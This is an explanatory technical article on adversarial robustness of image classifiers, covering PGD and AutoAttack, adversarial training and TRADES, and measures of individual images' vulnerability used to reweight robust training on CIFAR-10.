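# Differences in how individual inputs respond to adversarial attack, and their use in weighting robust training

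## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and average robustness

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied these attacks mostly in image classification, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly gets none of them right under attack. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. It helps a good deal, but more on some images than on others. The trained network withstands every known attack on some images and fails on others after a few steps of a simple attack. Researchers have tried to measure these differences and use the measurements as weights in training.

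### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest logit. Training usually uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how wrong a prediction is. This loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label, $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction that lowers the average loss. Most attacks instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss.

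The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The photographs fall into ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Most of the experiments use the networks ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, ten times as wide as in the basic design, and about 46 million parameters. Neither network is recent, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports results on both, which keeps the numbers comparable across years.

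### The attacker's budget and the PGD attack

A threat model lays down what the attacker knows and may do. In the usual one the attacker knows the whole network, parameters included, and may replace $x$ with any $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The maximum norm on the left is the size of the largest single change. The attacker may therefore alter all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, provided that no value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The customary budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255 on which images store colour. (Some papers use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255.)

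*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption behind this budget, which is that an image's true label should stay the same everywhere within it. This assumption does not always hold. In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would limit human accuracy to near 90%. The attack may therefore have turned some of the images that look most vulnerable into pictures of something else.

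Finding the worst $x'$ within the budget is an optimisation problem, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both testing and training. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y))\big)$$

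Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only its sign, and moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. With $\alpha$ = 2/255, a value can move from its original setting to the edge of the budget in four steps, so the later steps of the 20-step attack PGD-20 mostly revise values whose gradient has changed sign.

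PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but this proved too optimistic for some defences.

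### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Over $n$ training images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training iteration runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, typically for ten steps, and then makes one ordinary parameter update on the results. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on natural images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of natural CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary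 training and 87.3% after adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under their twenty-step attack.

This objective gives every image the same weight, $1/n$, whether the attack barely changes its loss or always causes a misclassification. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this is a mistake and proposes unequal weights. Even with equal weights, cross-entropy gives more influence to the images on which the network does badly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so an attacked image with a true-class probability of 0.99 contributes almost nothing to the update, while one at 0.1 contributes a lot. Any explicit weight multiplies this existing influence.

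The main alternative to this objective is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple split. An input counts as a robust error either because the network already misclassifies it, or because the network classifies it correctly but a decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach. Robust error is thus natural error plus what they call boundary error, and TRADES has a term for each:

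$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the natural image. The second penalises any difference between the network's probabilities on the natural image, $p(x_i)$, and on its attacked version, $p(x_i')$. It measures that difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same classes is

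$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{k} P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a network with two classes gives the natural image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If an attack shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. If the attack shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the second case gives 0.51, so the divergence depends on their order.

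The penalty does not use the label. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog and the attack leaves its probabilities unchanged, the penalty is zero, and only the first term of the loss discourages the mistake. Zhang and colleagues count the absence of a label as an advantage, because unlabelled images can then be used for the penalty.

The coefficient $\beta$ (they write it as $1/\lambda$) controls the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered natural accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it further to 5 added another six points of robustness but lowered natural accuracy by a little over five points, a much larger loss for each point of robustness gained.

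### What the average leaves out

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Average robustness, which most papers call robust accuracy, is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\, f_\theta \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ for every } x_i' \text{ with } \|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

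Each input adds a one or a zero to this sum, so the average does not show which inputs added which. The WideResNet-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES has 84.92% natural accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. Out of every hundred test images, about 15 are misclassified without any attack, 28 are misclassified only under attack, and 57 are classified correctly in both cases. A different network could have the same accuracy under attack but classify quite different images correctly. The average also does not distinguish an image that is misclassified after a change of 1/255 from one that is classified correctly until the change reaches 7/255.

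Even grouping images by class shows how much average robustness can hide. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) cites figures for PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. After ordinary training, the model correctly classifies about 89% of natural cat images and 96% of natural ship images. After adversarial training, and under a PGD attack, the figures are about 17% and 59%, so the gap between the classes grows from seven points to 42. A training method that improved accuracy under attack on ships but reduced it on cats could raise the average while making the least robust images even less robust.

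### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute average robustness exactly for networks of this size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Another attack might succeed on some of those images, so the count is only an upper bound on robustness. A weak attack can make the network look much more robust than it is.

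How badly it can flatter became clear when Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack. This is a fixed sequence of four attacks, and an image counts as lost if any of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same step rule with a different loss, and pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
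- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all, only random changes and the network's output scores.

The second attack addresses a weakness in cross-entropy. Multiplying all logits by a thousand changes no prediction, but it can push the true-class probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which misleading or vanishing gradients make a network look more robust than it is. The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids the problem by dividing the difference between competing logits by another difference of logits, so the common scale cancels. In Croce and Hein's survey, one network whose gradients vanished in this way scored 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.22% under the full sequence. Another network fell from 89.48% under APGD-CE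 to zero under targeted APGD-DLR.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published networks, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them. Sound defences also lose robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though much less. The robust accuracy of the TRADES network above fell to 53.08%.

Accuracy under AutoAttack is itself only an upper bound on robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a defence that modifies the activations of an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. A network from Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, leads on best known robust accuracy, with 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% average robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged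 Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

Most robust networks are far from that. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged results for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at this budget and found 87.49% natural accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their natural accuracy was about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

The experiments on weighting individual inputs mostly start lower again, with small networks and no extra data. Fakorede and colleagues trained the two unweighted methods four times each on CIFAR-10, and their averages give a fair idea of what a weighted method has to beat:

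| Network and training | Natural accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 86.17% | 54.45% | 51.90% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 85.20% | 54.81% | 53.09% |

The AutoAttack figures varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.35 points. A gain of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, and the 0.4-point difference between the two methods on ResNet-18 may well be noise.

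### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robustness on test images falls late in adversarial training while robustness on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the error on attacked CIFAR-10 test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

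Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting, though hard examples are one suspected cause. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best checkpoint, it matched the 43.4% error that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, and most of the apparent progress since 2017 disappeared. Comparing a weighted method at its best checkpoint with an unweighted one at its last can therefore show an eight-point gain that has nothing to do with the weights.

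## How differently individual inputs respond to the same attack

The figures above for cats and ships come from two different networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured natural accuracy on an ordinary network and accuracy under PGD on an adversarially trained one. The drop from one to the other therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the damage that adversarial training does to natural accuracy. Their results for four classes also include the robust network's natural accuracy, which separates the two effects:

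| Class | Ordinary network, natural images | Robust network, natural images | Robust network, under PGD | Share of the robust network's correct images that stay correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 27% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 46% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 63% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70% |

Within the robust network, the attack lowers accuracy by 48 points on cats and 34 on ships. The comparison across two networks gives drops of 71 and 37 points, so about a third of the apparent drop for cats happens before any attack. The difference between the classes is still large. Of the images that the robust network classifies correctly before the attack, about one in four cats and nearly two in three ships are still classified correctly after it.

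The ordinary network shows no such difference, because PGD fools it on every image of every class. Class differences under attack appear only when training has enabled the network to classify some of the attacked images correctly.

### How stable the class differences are

Xu and colleagues saw similar differences with a wider network, with photographs of house numbers, and with a defence that adds random noise to the input. To test how far the pattern depends on the network, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared the class accuracies of several ordinarily trained architectures on CIFAR-10. Every pair scored above 0.93 on a similarity measure where 1 means an identical pattern. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay left the score above 0.97. Ordinarily trained networks also had accuracy gaps between classes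 on natural images, though adversarial training usually made them larger.

This suggests that the data is the main cause. Benz and colleagues suspect that a class does badly when another class looks like it. Their network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of related things, most of the mistakes stayed within a group. But the most vulnerable class depends on what disturbs the image. Cats fared worst under attack, while dogs fared worst under most of the natural disturbances tested, such as frost and pixelation.

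Later work has mostly accepted the finding and looked for remedies. *GF-Score* (2026) lists about ten such efforts and cites a 2021 analysis by Tian and colleagues that found the class patterns to be systematic.

### Differences between inputs of one class

A class average also hides differences between images, since a quarter of the correctly classified cats withstand the attack and the rest do not. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the difference in the logits. They trained ResNet-18 three times normally and three times adversarially. For each image they recorded the logit gap, the largest logit minus the second largest. When the network is right, this gap is how far the true class's logit exceeds the next highest.

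Ordinary networks produced large gaps, while in robust networks the gaps clustered near zero and few exceeded five. Seguin and colleagues then attacked the networks with the two gradient attacks that AutoAttack runs first. In the robust networks, a large gap was a strong sign that the prediction would hold. In the ordinary networks, the attacks succeeded on every image, whatever the gap. A network's confidence is therefore informative about vulnerability only after adversarial training.

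The two kinds of network are also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images of each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed by more than half the length of the list. Between an ordinary and a robust network, 11.8% of images moved that far. Between two robust networks only about 1.1% did. Robust networks favoured objects on plain backgrounds. If confidence is a fair guide to vulnerability in robust networks, then an image's vulnerability depends on how the network was trained, but hardly on the random start of a particular training run. (These networks were fairly weak, with 74.0% natural accuracy and 41.5% under the two attacks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to better ones.)

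The loss gives another way to compare inputs. According to Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, PGD raises the loss more on inputs whose natural loss is already high. These are the inputs to whose true class the network gives a low probability. This is a theorem and not a measurement, and they report no loss increases for real images. The proof starts from a first-order approximation of what the attack achieves:

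$$L(x') \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

The norm on the right is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all colour values. The attack moves each colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so each contributes $\varepsilon$ times the size of its gradient to the increase. Fakorede and colleagues then borrow a lemma that an input with a higher loss always has a larger gradient. Together, these steps imply that the attack increases the loss more for inputs with a higher natural loss.

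The lemma is the weak step. The gradient with respect to the image depends on how sensitive the loss is to the logits and how sensitive the logits are to the pixels. The first sensitivity grows with the loss, but the second can differ from image to image in a deep network and need not grow with the loss. The first-order approximation is also accurate only for small changes, while PGD takes many steps over a curved loss surface. The theorem is best read as describing a plausible tendency. The paper mainly uses it to justify giving each training image its own attack budget.

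Seguin and colleagues' mathematical model of the logits predicts that an attack disturbs the logits *more* when the gap is large. This need not conflict with the previous result, which concerns the loss. An attack can shrink a confident image's logit gap by more than an uncertain image's and still raise its loss by less, because the loss is nearly flat when the network is very confident. With two classes, for example, shrinking the gap from 10 to 5 raises the loss by less than 0.01, while moving it from 1 to −1 raises the loss by 1.0.

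### What happens in a linear classifier

The simplest model makes the point sharper. Let there be two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel value and $b$ is a constant. The margin of an input is

$$m(x) = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

which is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and this changes the margin by $y \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. The attacker can minimise each term of the sum separately. The best choice is $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which makes the term equal to $-\varepsilon |w_i|$. Adding up the terms gives

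$$m(x') = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, use the general version, in which a different limit on the perturbation calls for a different norm of $w$.

The amount $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ does not depend on $x$, so every input loses the same margin and the order of the inputs by margin does not change. The attack changes a correct prediction exactly when the natural margin is smaller than this amount. Running the attack therefore gives no information about vulnerability beyond what the natural margins already provide.

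Other quantities still change by different amounts. With the true-class probability equal to $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and an attack that costs every input a margin of 2, three inputs respond as follows:

| Natural margin | Margin under attack | Increase in loss | Fall in true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| −2 | −4 | 1.89 | 0.10 |

The input that the classifier already got wrong shows the largest change in loss, while the input near the decision boundary shows the largest change in probability. All three inputs show the same change in margin. The 2024 theorem of Fakorede and colleagues holds exactly in this model, even though the attack does the same thing to every input. A larger gap between natural and adversarial loss therefore does not by itself show that an input is more exposed than its natural margin suggests. Hard examples can show a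 larger gap merely because their natural loss is high.

A gap can add information to the natural margin in two situations. The first is when the network is nonlinear. The gradient of the margin then takes the place of $w$ and differs from image to image, so two images with equal margins can lose different amounts. The second is when there are more than two classes, even if the classifier is linear. With a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, an image of class $y$ has a separate margin over every rival $j$, and the attack can reduce that margin by $\varepsilon\|w_y - w_j\|_1$. Suppose a cat image leads the dog class by 2 and the frog class by 3. If the attack can take 1.5 off the lead over dog and 3.5 off the lead over frog, it can change the prediction to frog, although dog was the closer rival.

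In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied robust networks, most of them from RobustBench. They ran the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images, without a limit on the size of the change, to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary. They then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by natural logit gap, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs.

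The correlation was strong in most networks and reached 0.86. At that value, the natural logit gap orders about 93% of pairs correctly. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had much weaker correlations, and both were trained with methods that explicitly push the decision boundary away from the training images. FAB finds only an upper bound on the true distance, so some of the disagreement may come from error in the attack. In most robust networks, one ordinary prediction therefore gives most of the ranking that a full attack would give. An attack-based measure can add only the rest, though that could matter for images near the edge of the budget.

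### Different attacks on the same input

In the two-class linear model, all attacks that reach the optimum produce the same ranking of inputs, but in real networks the ranking may depend on the attack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares PGD with a version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack that takes the same steps as PGD but has a different objective. PGD lowers the probability of the true class, whereas CW raises the largest wrong logit relative to the true one.

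Gao and colleagues ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability to each of two attacks and took the top 10,000 from each ranking. Their plots for a network from ordinary adversarial training and one from weighted training both show far more images on which the two rankings disagree than images on which they agree. They do not report how many images the two lists share. Two unrelated lists of this length would share about 2,000 images by chance, so a count would have shown how close the rankings are to being unrelated.

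A more serious problem is that the comparison changes the score along with the attack. Gao and colleagues scored PGD by the true-class probability of the attacked image, and CW by the margin between that probability and the probability of the most likely wrong class. These scores can rank the same attacked images differently. Suppose the network gives one image a true-class probability of 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. It gives a second image a true-class probability of 0.45 and puts the remaining 0.55 on a single wrong class. The first image is more vulnerable by true-class probability, although the network still classifies it correctly by a wide margin. The margin score instead ranks the second image as more vulnerable, and the network misclassifies that one. Some of the disagreement between the lists surely comes from this difference in scoring, but measuring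 how much would require a test that applies one score to both attacks.

The worry behind the comparison is still reasonable. Weights based on PGD alone may neglect images that PGD cannot break but another attack can. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues proposed locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT). It generates a PGD version and a CW version of each training image and weights the loss of each version by its own vulnerability. The loss for one image is

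$$[C - \omega_{P} - \omega_{C}]_+\,L(x) + \omega_{P}\,L(x'_{P}) + \omega_{C}\,L(x'_{C})$$

Here $x'_P$ and $x'_C$ are the two attacked versions, $\omega_P$ and $\omega_C$ are their weights, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The constant $C$ sets a minimum total weight. If neither attack has much effect on an image, both weights are close to zero, and the natural image gets the rest of the minimum weight so that training still uses the image.

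On ResNet-18, LRAT raised accuracy under the two attacks used in training, from 51.16% to 53.01% for PGD and from 49.74% to 50.49% for CW, with natural accuracy almost unchanged. It made no difference under AutoAttack, a stronger test. AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 was 48.57% with ordinary adversarial training and 48.60% with LRAT, a difference well within the variation between runs of the test. On a wider network, it went from 46.21% to 46.13%.

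In an experiment that kept both weighted attacks but removed the minimum weight, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.80%, slightly below that of unweighted training. The minimum weight therefore only made up for a loss that the vulnerability weights had caused. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the small effect under AutoAttack and attribute it to inconsistency between attacks, since AutoAttack was not used in training. They may be right, but the result would look the same if the weights had merely fitted the network to PGD and CW. In any case, a method that has to anticipate every attack in training would take a lot of computation, because each additional attack needs its own steps for every image.

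### Robust and non-robust features

One influential explanation of why some images are easier to attack than others, which Fakorede and colleagues take from Ilyas, Tsipras and their co-workers, starts from the features a network learns. A robust feature remains correlated with the true label under attack. A non-robust feature predicts the label well on natural images, but a small perturbation can destroy or even reverse the correlation. An ordinary network uses both kinds. Adversarial training teaches the network to rely on the robust ones, which would explain why it reduces accuracy on natural images.

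Hu and colleagues use a version of an example from Tsipras that shows both effects. Each input has four strong features that average $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and 48 weak features that average $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift each one by 0.75. In the first class, the attack reduces the strong features' average to 0.25, which still has the correct sign, but changes the weak features' average to $-0.25$, which has the wrong sign.

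If the classes are equally common, the best ordinary classifier uses all 52 features. When its score is scaled so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its average margin is 4, and it classifies nearly every natural input correctly. The attack lowers the average margin by 5.25, to −1.25, and accuracy falls to about 11%. The best robust classifier gives the weak features no weight. On the same scale, its average margin is only 2, for a natural accuracy of about 98%, but the attack lowers that margin by just 1.5, to 0.5, which leaves accuracy at about 69%.

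The example explains the loss of natural accuracy well but barely explains the differences between inputs. Both classifiers are linear, so an attack reduces a given classifier's margin by the same amount on every input. Features can explain why one cat image withstands an attack and another does not only if images differ in how strongly their robust features indicate the label. Fakorede and colleagues (2023) argue that they do, and that an attack does the most harm where the link between features and label is already weak, but they do not measure it.

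The example also doesn't produce differences between classes unless one class is more common. Hu and colleagues show that if one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the robust classifier misclassifies half of the rarer class's natural inputs and fewer than one in a thousand of the common class's. Such imbalance could matter a good deal in practice, but it cannot explain why cat images in CIFAR-10 are vulnerable, because that dataset has the same number of images in each class.

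Benz and colleagues tested the account more directly. They built one training set with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. They found class gaps in both networks and concluded that the robustness of the features has little to do with the gaps. The test measured class accuracy, however, so the result is less informative about vulnerability to attack.

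There are also doubts about whether features explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that manipulate predictive features from attacks that exploit what it calls adversarial bugs. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs strikingly well, but lost their robustness when the perturbation was large enough to manipulate the predictive features. If that is right, the images that remain vulnerable after adversarial training may be mostly those whose predictive features can be manipulated within the attacker's perturbation budget. That would support the features explanation for robust networks in particular.

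### Classes with unequal variances

Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which produces class differences even when the classes are equally common. In their model, the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The two distributions have opposite centres, but one is more spread out, which makes its class harder to classify. All features are equally informative, so the best linear classifier adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold, and adversarial training can change only that threshold.

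The effect appears even with a single feature. Suppose the easy class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest natural errors is −0.34. An attacker with a budget of 1 can push every input one unit towards the other class. Training against this attacker amounts to solving the original problem with the centres at −1 and +1, which moves the best threshold to 0.24, closer to the hard class's centre.

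| Threshold | Easy class, natural error | Hard class, natural error | Easy class, error under attack | Hard class, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−0.34) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Robust (0.24) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

With the ordinary threshold, the attack succeeds about equally often on both classes. The robust threshold lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it does so by increasing errors on the hard class to reduce them on the easy one. Inputs in the easy class are close together, so a small move of the threshold protects many of them while exposing fewer of the widely scattered inputs in the hard class. The training objective includes only the average error, so it doesn't penalize this tradeoff.

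The model correctly predicts that adversarial training raises the natural error of the hard class, but it also predicts that the natural error of the easy class falls. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, that error rose from 3.5% to 6.4% for ships and from 1.8% to 6.1% for automobiles. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the model has no non-robust features to lose. Hu and colleagues, who call the model a toy example, show that losing such features lowers accuracy in every class, so a realistic account probably needs to include this loss as well as the model's own mechanism.

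The model also assumes the unequal spread without explaining it. Cats may vary more than ships in pose and background, or they may have a closer neighbouring class, dogs, as Benz and colleagues suspect. The model does not show which explanation is right. Because its classifier is linear, the same attack always has the same outcome for two cats with the same natural margin.

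## Measures of one input's vulnerability

In a deep network, two cat images with the same natural margin can respond quite differently to the same attack. Treating them differently in training requires a measure of each one's vulnerability. Researchers have proposed computing it from the natural image alone, from a comparison of the natural image with its attacked version, or from the size or progress of the attack. These measures can rank the same inputs very differently.

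### The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction

The most direct measure is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. Ngnawé and colleagues define it as

$$d(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for $x$. An image with $d(x)$ = 3/255 is within easy reach of an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255, while one at 12/255 is out of reach. The measure is continuous, and it covers every budget at once. In a linear classifier with two classes, it is the size of the margin divided by $\|w\|_1$.

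Researchers generally can't compute an input's distance to the nearest decision boundary exactly for deep networks, so they estimate it with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool, one of the simplest, treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to where the nearest decision boundary would then be, and repeats until the prediction changes. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is also designed to stay close to the original image. These attacks give only an upper bound on the distance.

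The bound seems to be fairly tight on average. Ngnawé and colleagues counted the correctly classified test images whose FAB distance exceeded 8/255 and compared their share with the accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. Errors on single images could be larger, since errors in opposite directions cancel in this comparison.

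The main drawback is the amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks by how close they come to the smallest perturbation that any of them found, with 100 as the best score. On one of its networks, FAB scored 97.7 but needed 317 forward passes (which compute the network's output) and 1,573 backward passes (which compute gradients). DeepFool scored 67 with only about 48 of each. A ten-step PGD attack, which adversarial training already runs, takes about ten of each, so FAB needs nearly a hundred times as many passes in total. That is practical for evaluating a finished network, but rarely for every batch of a training run, so training methods that use FAB have to stop it early.

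The distance can also be misleading for inputs that the network already misclassifies. Its definition uses the predicted class rather than the true one, so an image of a cat that the network confidently classifies as a dog can have a large distance and look safe. Setting the distance to zero for every misclassified input fixes this, but then the distance no longer distinguishes inputs the network gets slightly wrong from those it gets badly wrong.

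Even a correct distance describes only the nearest point of failure. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two images can be equally far from the boundary while one has many more harmful perturbations around it. In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) propose adding a second quantity, the network's reliance on fine detail. They measured it by removing the highest-frequency parts of each image step by step until the prediction changed. To keep its predictions, a robust ResNet-18 needed on average about nine of the 32 frequency bands beyond the coarsest content for cats, the most vulnerable class, but only about one for automobiles, the least vulnerable. This fits the idea that attacks mostly disturb fine detail, but comparing two class averages can't show that the quantity works for single images.

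### The least number of PGD steps

A much cheaper substitute for distance is the number of steps that PGD needs before the network makes a mistake. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* uses this count, written $\kappa$, and obtains it during the attack:

1. Set $\tilde{x}$ to the natural image and $\kappa$ to 0.
2. If the network classifies $\tilde{x}$ correctly, add 1 to $\kappa$.
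3. Move $\tilde{x}$ by one PGD step and project it back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.

The network trains on the final attacked image $\tilde{x}$. Each PGD step already requires a forward pass, so the count adds almost no computation.

With the usual $K$ = 10, the count has eleven possible values, from 0 for an image that the network misclassifies at every check to 10 for one that it always classifies correctly. The highest value is ambiguous because the loop checks the image before each step but not after the last one, so an image that the network first misclassifies after the tenth step gets the same count as one that withstands the whole attack. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) plotted the counts for CIFAR-10 and found images at 10 that were not robust. These were a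 small share of the images at 10, but the method gives them the smallest weight, as if they were safe. The loop also continues after the first misclassification, so an image that crosses the decision boundary and comes back gets a higher count than it would if the loop stopped there.

The 2020 paper treats the count $\kappa$, multiplied by the step size $\alpha$, as a distance. This works for the first few steps at best. With $\alpha$ = 2/255, ten steps would mean a distance of 20/255, but the projection keeps every attacked image within 8/255 of the original. A colour value can reach that limit in four steps, so the difference between counts of 6 and 9 mostly reflects how long PGD took to find the right direction.

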